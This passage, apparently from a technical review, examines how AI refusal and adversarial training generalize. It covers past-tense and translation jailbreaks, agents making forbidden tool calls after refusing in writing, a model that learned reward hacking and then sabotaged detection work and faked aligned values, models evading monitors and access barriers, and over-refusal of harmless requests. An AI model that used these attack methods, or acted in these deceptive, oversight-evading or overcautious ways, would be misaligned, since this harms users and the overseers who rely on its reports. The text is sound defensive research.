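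The model refused past-tense requests on subjects it had not seen in fine-tuning, so refusal generalized easily to new subjects. However, it had not generalized to the past tense until the training set included past-tense examples. Over-refusal rose quickly, although more data might have eased the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Developers have been able to train on past-tense requests since 2024, so a good score on them today would be weak evidence that refusal training generalizes. Similar framings still have some effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that reviewers found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a request looked like an academic or historical exercise.

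### Language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that preference training tends to generalize across languages even though it failed to generalize across tenses. But refusals carry over only if the model handles the language well. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79% of the requests when they could choose the language that worked best. The rate was much lower for widely used languages.

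Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful single-turn requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), 94.67% of its replies were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat site, 99.53% were harmless. It refused almost no harmless requests in either setting.

The results for all seven languages are combined into one average, which could hide a weak result in one of them. For example, six languages at 96% and one at 87% would give about the same figure. All seven are also widely used. The test supports the claim that refusals now work across major languages, but it doesn't show whether the gap that Yong and colleagues found has closed.

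### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This failure doesn't require an attacker, because a distressed person who keeps writing moves outside the specified set without trying to.

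OpenAI then worked on these cases directly. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesired responses by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that the company put the new model's reliability in longer, harder conversations at over 95%. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. A rate above 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the later tests must have been much harder, unless the model had become far worse in between. Each figure describes performance on a particular set of difficult conversations.

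Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 allow a rough comparison between single requests and conversations in which a simulated user pursues a harmful aim over several turns. The figures exclude the effects of the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production.

| Subject | Single turn, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Conversation, chat site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
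| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

A conversation counts as a success only if every reply in it is appropriate, which makes lower scores likely. If each of ten replies had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, all ten would be acceptable 93% of the time. The self-harm score of 60% is well below that, even allowing for its 14-point margin of error. But the rubric for conversations is also stricter, since it covers faults such as validating self-harm as a way of coping.

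Anthropic's reviewers saw a more specific weakness, in which the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The chat site's system prompt greatly improved results on self-harm and child safety, but not on elections. Developers who build on the model without such a prompt get the weaker behavior.

### Agent tasks

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a patient database or a payment system. It acts through tool calls, which are structured messages that a program carries out. Most refusal training teaches a model what to write, which raises the question of whether it also affects the tool calls the model makes.

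In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models jailbreak prompts in simulated workplaces with tools for reaching sensitive data. With an ordinary system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of tests, while the other five made none in 21–33%. Claude's lead came mainly from using no tools in 74% of its tests. In tests where a model used a tool, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. Sometimes a model refused in writing and made the forbidden call anyway. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 79% of the tests in which it wrote a refusal, and Claude in 7%.

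Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, first as plain chat and then in a version with tools, and checked the tool calls against fixed rules. The last column, calculated from their published rates, shows how often models made unsafe calls on requests they had not refused in chat.

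| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model used tools more safely on requests it refused in chat, but for Qwen the difference was small. Refusal may carry over from chat to tool use less than these differences suggest, because the requests a model refuses in chat are probably more blatant. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. Every tool call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

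The models' activations offer a partial explanation. Gupta and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests, and in four of the five models the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) also found that such signals deteriorate in agent settings. But when Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its strength in chat, most models still made most of their unsafe tool calls. Where restoring it did reduce unsafe calls, it did so mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

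Training on text can nevertheless change a model's actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), refusal training without tool calls reduced harmful tool use by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The test requests concerned behaviors absent from training, and the models still handled the harmless test tasks. This is the best evidence against a strict boundary between chat and action, but it comes from a single training run per model, and the same training method gave no clear result in other models.

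A few refusal examples from the new setting may be a more dependable remedy. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained an agent to operate a computer on a data mixture that included 81 examples of refusal during computer use. The agent avoided 66.3% of attacks, compared with 13.0% when trained without those examples.

Current commercial models do better than the small open ones. Fable 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests as a coding agent and 85.7% of harmful computer tasks, again without the production safeguards. Both rates are below its 94.67% on single-turn requests, but the requests differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

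### Safety lessons from chat and misconduct in coding

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reports an experiment that separates the effect of safety training from differences between models. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task, for example by making a test report success for code that doesn't work. The team taught a pretrained model about such tricks through specially written documents or prompts, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to cheating.

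The model learned to cheat, as the team expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and pretended to share its developers' values. When the team used it as a coding agent on a project for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried ordinary safety training, using RLHF with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A developer who tested it only with questions and answers would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

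The user in the sabotage test asked for nothing harmful, so this is a test of safety training in general rather than of refusals. It supports the claim that training on one kind of prompt can leave behavior on another kind largely unchanged. But the model had learned to cheat while coding, so another possible explanation is that the chat training had more to undo in agent tasks than in conversation. Refusal training might generalize further in a model without that history. The team also gave the model its knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the 12% does not estimate how released models behave.

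Three remedies worked. The first was to prevent the cheating, and the second was to make the prompts used for safety training more varied, which enlarges the specified set. The third, inoculation prompting, added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated almost every time, but other misalignment fell by 75–90%, even though the rewarded actions were the same and only the prompt's description of them had changed. What a model learns from an example thus seems to depend on how the training presents it, which is a reason to think that explanations could help safety training generalize further.

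### Training on reasons and principles

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), developers build the training data by giving a reasoning model a prompt and the policy for that prompt's safety category. The model writes out its reasoning and a reply, and developers then fine-tune a model on both. The same model can fill both roles, as at OpenAI, or a stronger model can generate the data for a weaker one.

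Guan and colleagues tested whether safety training carries over to kinds of prompts it leaves out. They trained versions of OpenAI's o1 on safety data that was only in English or contained no encoded requests. These versions handled other languages and encodings about as well as the full o1, even though Wei and colleagues had used encoded requests to illustrate mismatched generalization.

Yet o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason over its usage policies, gave harmful answers to 78% of past-tense requests in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's test, compared with 2% of direct requests. Summaries of its reasoning often showed it acknowledging that a request might be harmful and then treating it as a question about history. Its answers tended to be less specific than those of other models, so the 78% figure overstates how useful they would be to an attacker. Reasoning over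 a policy helps a model recognize an unfamiliar form of request, but the model can still misapply the policy.

Anthropic moved in a similar direction with the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training, which replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. The system card for Fable 5.1 compares successive Claude models. Fable 5.1 scored about two points lower than its predecessor on harmful single-turn requests, but the models differ in much besides their training on the constitution. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same prompts, one with reasons and one with only rules.

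OpenAI teaches its models the Model Spec, its written account of how they should behave, through a large and varied set of examples. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether this training carries over to new situations. The tests compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both at their highest reasoning effort.

| Behavior in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
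| Tries to get around a monitor that has denied an action | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks off-limits systems during very hard security tasks | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training. It made no training tasks to match the third, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. Results on these tests are better evidence of generalization than a score on familiar prompts, but they can't show that principles made the difference, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining data and the grading of Astra's work. The 19% shows that the training did not generalize to every new case, even within a narrow family of tests. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere, and that models may recognize when they are being tested.

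### The same examples in a different order

If a safeguard improves after developers add examples, it is hard to tell whether the training generalizes better or covers more cases. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the same examples and changing their order. They cleaned and combined the two public collections described above, then trained models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, in versions that lacked built-in refusals.

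For each prompt, they compared the untrained model's own reply ŷ with the safe and the harmful reply:

m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁺)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁻))

Here e turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and cos is high when two such lists point in similar directions. A pair with a high m is easy, because the model already leans toward the safe reply. Training had three stages, from easy to hard, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage. After each stage, the current model replaced the frozen copy π₀ in the DPO formula.

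The team tested the models on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on prompts from three other datasets of harmful requests. The arrows point from ordinary DPO to the new method.

| Model | Safe reply ranked higher, familiar pairs | Harmful replies, unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.9% → 90.0% | 22.2% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.1% → 88.8% | 38.1% → 13.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 83.6% → 85.3% | 10.3% → 2.6% |

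A developer who looked only at the familiar pairs would have seen almost no benefit and would have ranked Yi last, although it was the safest on unfamiliar prompts. The two columns measure different things and cover only three models, but the results fit the argument that success on the specified set is weak evidence about performance outside it.

Ordinary DPO also lowered the rate of harmful replies to the unfamiliar prompts, from about 85% without any safety training to 23.5%. The curriculum lowered it further, to 9.9%, with over-refusal at or near zero.

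Kumar and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the test prompts were, which few studies of refusal do. A classifier could tell them from the training prompts with a score of at least 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kinds of harm that were rare in training made up 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The curriculum cut harmful replies from 29.7% to 7.5% on these rare kinds and from 16.5% to 4.4% on the common ones. The team emphasizes that the drop in percentage points was larger for the rare kinds. But both rates fell by about three-quarters, so the curriculum seems to help about as much on common kinds of harm as on rare ones.

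The training also affected later parts of replies, suppressing harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer. This would explain why attacks that supply the opening of a reply succeeded less often, with their success rate on Qwen3 falling from 60.0% to 23.5%.

The training examples were the same, so a larger specified set can't explain these gains. How far training on a fixed set generalizes can depend on the method. But the unfamiliar prompts were still written requests for harmful text, and the experiments included no tool use. Attacks on the improved models still succeeded 20.9% of the time, averaged over five kinds of jailbreak, down from 37.4%.

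## Adversarial training of language models

Fine-tuning a model on past-tense requests fixes a weakness that researchers already know about. Adversarial training instead searches for new weaknesses, as it does within an Lp ball for images. How far the protection extends depends partly on which inputs the search covers.

### An early attempt with human attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the research organization Redwood Research let attackers write anything they liked. The team wanted methods for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and practiced on a low-stakes task. One language model continued short stories, and a second, trained as a classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt.

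The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts. Paid contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that it missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After the classifier had trained on all of these examples, the average time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier became harder to attack with the tool even before its training included examples made that way, so some robustness carried over between methods.

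Adversarial training did not reduce the classifier's ordinary performance, although Lp training usually does. On 100,033 new excerpts, each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. But failures on ordinary text were already so rare that this test could hardly have detected an improvement.

An attacker could still expect to succeed within half an hour. Most of the failures that contractors found in the final classifier were borderline cases, such as an implied death. When the researchers attacked it with different strategies, they found that it also missed direct injuries. Testing by the contractors who had supplied the training examples therefore made the classifier look safer than it was.

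### Searching among embeddings

Human attackers are slow, and so are programs that search for adversarial text. A program can't change a word by a small amount, so it has to try many replacements. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, calculated that an earlier method needed 2,570 passes through the model to make one adversarial string for training. Their own method, continuous adversarial training, needs 20. A model converts tokens into lists of numbers, called embeddings, before processing them, and this method searches among embeddings because they can change by any amount.

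One round of training works as follows:

1. The program takes a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal from the training set, and converts the request into embeddings.
2. It computes which small change to each embedding would make the harmful reply more probable, and changes the embeddings accordingly. It does this ten times, keeping each embedding within an L2 distance ε of its original value.
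3. It keeps the altered embeddings fixed and updates the model so that the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful reply less probable.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective compactly. In the notation used above for preference training, it is

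min over θ of −α · E [ log π(y⁺|v(x) + δ*) − log π(y⁻|v(x) + δ*) ] − E [ log π(y|x) ]

Here v(x) is the request's list of embeddings, δ* is the change found by the search, and α sets the weight of safety relative to ordinary behavior. The first average is over harmful requests, and the second is over ordinary prompts x with good answers y. This has the same structure as Lp training, except that the search targets one particular harmful reply instead of any error.

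For Mistral 7B, Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 0.05 relative to the average size of an embedding. An attacker could submit any image in an Lp ball, but almost none of the altered embeddings within this limit correspond to text that a user could type. Any protection against a real jailbreak is therefore robustness that extends beyond the specified set.

Such protection occurs, but unevenly. The table shows attack success rates on 40 harmful requests. In the string attack, a search guided by the model's gradients finds characters to add to a request. In the rewriting attack, another language model repeatedly rewords the request.

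| Model | String attack, before → after | Rewriting attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% |

The search itself seems to matter. When the team fine-tuned Gemma with a variant of the method that left out the perturbations, the string attack succeeded almost as often as before.

Fu and Wang offer a theory of why training a model on altered embeddings helps it resist adversarial strings. They study a much simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a regression task in which an attacker alters the last few examples in the input. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under attack, and this limit falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. Altering the end of an input resembles adding a string to the end of a request, so the theory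 fits the large gains in the middle column of the table. The theory less clearly applies to attacks that reword the whole request.

### A cue in the grammar

Adversarial training can also teach a language model a spurious feature. The harmful requests in common training sets are mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a version of Zephyr 7B trained on adversarial strings refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The model answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands. It seems to have learned to refuse requests partly because of their grammatical form, much as an image classifier may learn to rely on a tint or a background.

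The team reports far fewer refusals of harmless commands after continuous training, but the share that Phi-3 Mini answered still fell from 97.5% to 65%. On 5,700 exam questions presented as chat messages, the ordinary Zephyr refused none, the version trained on strings refused 308, and the one trained on embeddings refused 217. Standard exams often leave out the formatting that marks a message as chat, so they can miss these refusals.

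### Hidden layers and rephrased requests

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of a model's intermediate layers, which may represent more abstract features of a request. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) motivates the method by noting that the failures developers search for often differ systematically from those that occur after deployment, a problem that applies equally to Lp defenses. In tests on images and text, the method improved robustness to some failures without any training examples of them. In the same experiments, robustness training sometimes made a model worse on new kinds of failure. A later variant, described in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), directs the perturbations at particular harmful behaviors.

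With circuit breakers, developers fine-tune a model to alter the internal states that would lead to a harmful answer, so that the answer breaks down. This training doesn't search for attacks, but it still depends on a set of examples that developers specify. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) notes that the choice of training data influences which harmful inputs trigger the effect.

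*MixAT* (2025) still searches among embeddings but changes where the search starts. Half of the training batches start from the original harmful requests, and half from versions that a language model has rephrased persuasively. Each rephrased request has its own ball of nearby embeddings. The table shows attack success rates against Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests, and the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

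| Training added | Rephrased requests | String attack | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding changes only | 40% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rephrased requests only | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT, with some strings | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Each of the two simpler methods protects well against the attack closest to its training but much less against the other. MixAT, which combines them, protects against both and against some other attacks. It reduced the success rate of two kinds of rewriting attack absent from its training to 0%, and that of jailbreaks written by people to 5%, compared with 57.5% after training on rephrased requests alone. Training also has to update the adversarial examples as the model changes. Preparing them all in advance raised the chance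 that at least one attack would succeed on Llama 3 8B from 25% to 52.5%.

These figures are uncertain because each request counts for 2.5 percentage points and results vary between training runs. For example, a second run of training on embedding changes gave 25% on rephrased requests instead of 40%. Even so, MixAT is good evidence that training on a varied set of specified attacks can protect against attacks outside that set.

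### Gaps in the training data

In its developers' tests on Llama 3 8B, attacks on the version of MixAT trained with strings had an overall success rate of 15%. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested the released model with a different set of attacks and measured 77%. They also used different requests and a different judge, but nearly all of the 77% came from one new attack. The other four attacks each succeeded on 1% to 4% of requests, so together they could account for at most 10% of requests.

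The new attack uses a diffusion language model to write fluent prompts. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere, not just after a prompt, so it can propose prompts that might have led to a given reply. Hu and colleagues argue that these prompts exploit weaknesses common to many models because the models learned from similar text. Prompts made to attack Llama transferred to five other models much better than adversarial strings did.

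They explain the weakness by splitting the error of adversarial training into two parts. Let ℓ(x, y) be the highest loss that any allowed change to prompt x can cause, where y is a harmful reply. Ideally, training would minimize the average of ℓ over q, the distribution of all prompts and harmful replies in natural language:

R = E over (x, y) from q of ℓ(x, y)

In practice, adversarial training minimizes the average worst-case loss over a fixed list of requests. Data-coverage error arises because the list represents the request distribution q poorly, and worst-case-search error arises because the search may miss the most damaging change near each prompt. Continuous adversarial training addresses only the search error. A better search around the listed requests won't reach a past-tense or translated request that lies far from all of them.

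This version of the coverage argument against Lp balls suggests a remedy. For each of 100 harmful behaviors, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts from a diffusion model and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers from the model they wanted to defend. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these prompts. To preserve the model's ordinary behavior, they penalized changes to the probabilities it gives to replies in ordinary conversations.

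The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests. The column for any attack also includes repeated attempts with the plain request.

| Training added | String attack | Rewriting attack | Random edits | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
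| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67% |
| MixAT, with strings | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| Sampled prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 54% |
| Sampled prompts and continuous | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

Continuous training cut the success rate of the string attack from 39% to 4%, but it cut the success rate of the sampled prompts only from 98% to 88%. A developer who tested the model only on strings, random edits and plain requests would have thought it nearly secure. These attacks count as successful if any of many attempts works, so the 88% doesn't mean that most individual prompts succeed.

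The last two rows support the split into two errors. Training on sampled prompts alone made the model much more robust to them but left it vulnerable to random edits, and adding the search removed that weakness. It also raised the success rate of sampled prompts from 23% to 32%, which may be a mild conflict between kinds of perturbation, like the one between Lp norms.

#### The bound and its assumptions

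Hu and colleagues prove that training on the diffusion model's prompts can stand in for training on natural ones. If R′ is the average of ℓ when the prompts come from the diffusion model, then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

M is the largest absolute value the loss can take. Here ε is an upper limit on the average distance between the natural distribution of prompts for a given harmful reply and the diffusion model's distribution, rather than the radius of a ball as before. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one set of prompts, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the loss stays between −5 and 5, M is 5, and an ε of 0.1 guarantees that the two averages differ by at most 1. When ε is 1, the limit is 10, the full range of the loss, so the theorem gives no information.

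The paper assumes that ε is small without measuring it. ε could be large, because two models that both write fluent text may still give very different probabilities to particular sentences. The bound also assumes that harmful replies come from their natural distribution and that training uses the diffusion model's whole output, whereas the experiment used a fixed collection of replies and 16 selected prompts for each. Finally, the bound concerns an average over natural prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst ones. The theorem is a good reason to want a better source of prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that the diffusion model is good enough.

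#### More samples, or a larger specified set

The experiments support this more directly. As the number of sampled prompts per behavior in training rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of sampled prompts in testing fell from 54% to 22%. (The 22% comes from a separate series of training runs, so it differs from the 32% in the table.) How effective the training prompts were mattered even more than their number. Models trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behavior resisted 78% of these attacks. Those trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%, less than the 46% for models trained on a single effective prompt per behavior.

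But the test prompts come from the same kind of generator as the new training prompts. The team drew the harmful requests for training and testing from separate collections, so the model did learn something general about these prompts. Still, its specified set may simply have grown to include fluent prompts in the diffusion model's style. Hu and colleagues cite failures on past-tense and translated requests when they introduce their method, but they don't test either kind in their main experiments or appendix.

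The best available check is the rewriting attack, which uses a different generator. On Llama, its success rate fell from 13% with continuous training to 8% with the new method, a difference that could be chance with 100 requests. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from 14% to 0%, which is less likely to be chance, though MixAT had already reached 2%. The new method also lowered the success rate of sampled prompts on Qwen, to 14% compared with 92% for continuous training.

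All the methods in this family make models answer far fewer harmless requests. Llama answered 66% of them before training and 46% after either continuous training or the new method. *MixAT* reports a steeper fall on the same benchmark, from 98% to 48% with continuous training, so the size of the loss depends heavily on how researchers run and score the test. On Qwen, continuous training alone lowered the rate from 75% to 54%, and the new method lowered it to 46%. Circuit breakers seem to avoid this loss, but their training data included the benchmark.

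### Longer strings

Some differences between training and testing, such as the length of the attack, cause much less trouble. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models on adversarial strings of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 120. Training on 20 tokens was enough to cut the attack's success by at least 30% in every setting, and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 for strings of 50 tokens.

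Their theory, which also uses a simplified transformer, gives a limit on the error under attack that depends on the ratio

√(length in testing) / (length in training)

By this ratio, doubling the training length should protect about equally well against strings four times as long. For example, training on 10 tokens and testing on 25-token strings gives 0.5, as does training on 20 tokens and testing on 100-token strings. When the team tested the five models with the attack used in training, the attack's success rate rose with the ratio in all of them, with correlations above 0.7. With two other methods of finding strings, the relationship held for only some of the models, although training still helped.

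The experiment also included attacks that add no strings. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate of a fictional framing from 76% to 0% on Vicuna 7B and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5 7B. The rewriting attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42%, but training on longer strings didn't lower it further, and at 50 tokens it was 55%. Raising the budget in L∞ training had a similar effect on unforeseen attacks.

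### New positions and larger models

Model size might matter, since a larger model may learn what the training attacks have in common. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) tested this mainly on language models turned into classifiers, for example to detect spam. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Size alone didn't reliably make them more robust. On movie reviews, a string attack almost always succeeded against the smallest model and succeeded less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, one model was easier to attack than another less than a fiftieth its size.

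The team then trained the models on strings placed at the end of the text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, usually without loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

Howe and colleagues tested whether this robustness transferred when the adversarial string was moved. When they inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model of any size reliably kept its robustness. This test used only one training run per model because it took a lot of compute. Still, it shows how limited the learned defense was, since changing only the string's position weakened it, even with the same classification task and the same method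 of finding the string.

Larger models also did not always generalize better. Training on the strong string attack protected models of all sizes about equally well against a weaker one. In the opposite direction, training on random strings gave small models slight protection against the strong attack and large models almost none.

At any given model size, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. When a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate on spam with less than twice as much computation, and the defender was at a greater disadvantage against a new kind of attack. But as models grew, the computation needed to attack them increased relative to the computation needed to defend them. If that trend continues well beyond 12 billion parameters, defense could eventually need less computation than attack,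 at least for attacks similar to those in training.

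## Filters and activation probes on unfamiliar inputs

Refusal training and adversarial training change the model. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put classifiers around it, such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which they can update without retraining the model. A classifier's task is narrower than the model's because it only has to separate harmful text from harmless text. But it also learns from a limited set of examples, so the coverage argument still applies.

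### From a text to a decision

A trained filter is usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled texts. It processes each new text from the beginning and outputs an estimated probability that the text is harmful. Developers can also use a general chat model as a filter by prompting it with a description of what to flag.

An activation probe avoids most of this computation, because the guarded model has already turned every token into a long list of activations. The simplest probe takes the list h from one layer, at the last token of the user's message, and computes

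score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a learned weight, b is a learned constant, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 entries, so training sets only 4,097 numbers.

The safeguard acts when the score is above a threshold. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe of this kind on 29 public datasets. At a threshold where the probe flagged 1% of harmless texts, it flagged 97.4% of harmful ones. A looser threshold raised these rates to 5% and 99.5%. The table applies both pairs of rates to a million requests, assuming for illustration that one in a thousand is harmful.

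| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 974 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| Loose | 995 of 1,000 | 49,950 | 2.0% |

Loosening the threshold catches 21 more harmful requests but adds almost 40,000 false alarms. When harmful requests are rare, developers therefore need a very low false-alarm rate, and the share of harmful requests a probe catches at that rate matters more than its average performance.

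Researchers often report the average instead, as the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe above has an AUC of 0.998.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Scores like this usually come from cross-validation. Researchers pool several datasets, shuffle the examples, train on four-fifths of them and test on the rest, then repeat until every example has been tested once. Each test set contains examples from the same sources as the training data. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this lets a probe succeed by recognizing the source. Of the 17 sources in the study, six contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones. One harmless source was a collection of emails from the company Enron, so a probe could label those correctly just by recognizing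 office email.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a probe on all the sources but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each source. The sources contained about 105,000 texts in total, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent processes, such as an email.

| Model whose activations the probe used | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, source left out |
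|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Llama probe scored a harmful text below a harmless one in 0.4% of pairs under cross-validation and in 8.8% when the source was left out of training. Accuracy on individual sources fell by 1 to 25 percentage points. The results were also hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 99% of the prompt injections in one agent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

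The weakness is more visible at a strict threshold. A later study, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), measured the share of harmful inputs that a Llama probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate on nine datasets left out of training. The share ranged from 5% to 78% and averaged 31%. In the example above, a probe that caught only 5% would catch about 50 harmful requests and miss 950, with the same 9,990 false alarms.

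Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test if a similar dataset remains. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. The Llama probe caught 71% of the requests across the two when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, and 45% when Fomin left out both at once.

Fomin warns that a small gap doesn't guarantee safety in deployment. The test uses fixed collections, so it can't reveal failures caused by attackers who adapt, new families of attack or gradual changes in what users write. The guarded model may change too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test probes on the model version they developed them for.

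Text filters are similarly uneven. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 97% of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's data but 29% of the jailbreaks. The Llama probe, tested at a similar false-alarm rate on sources left out of its training, flagged 65% of the plain harmful requests and 60% of the jailbreaks. ProtectAI's prompt-injection filter caught every attempt to extract a secret password but none of the plain harmful requests. These filters had different purposes and training data, so the comparison shows that they are specialized, but not how much worse any of them would do on a new source.

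### Cues that stand in for harm

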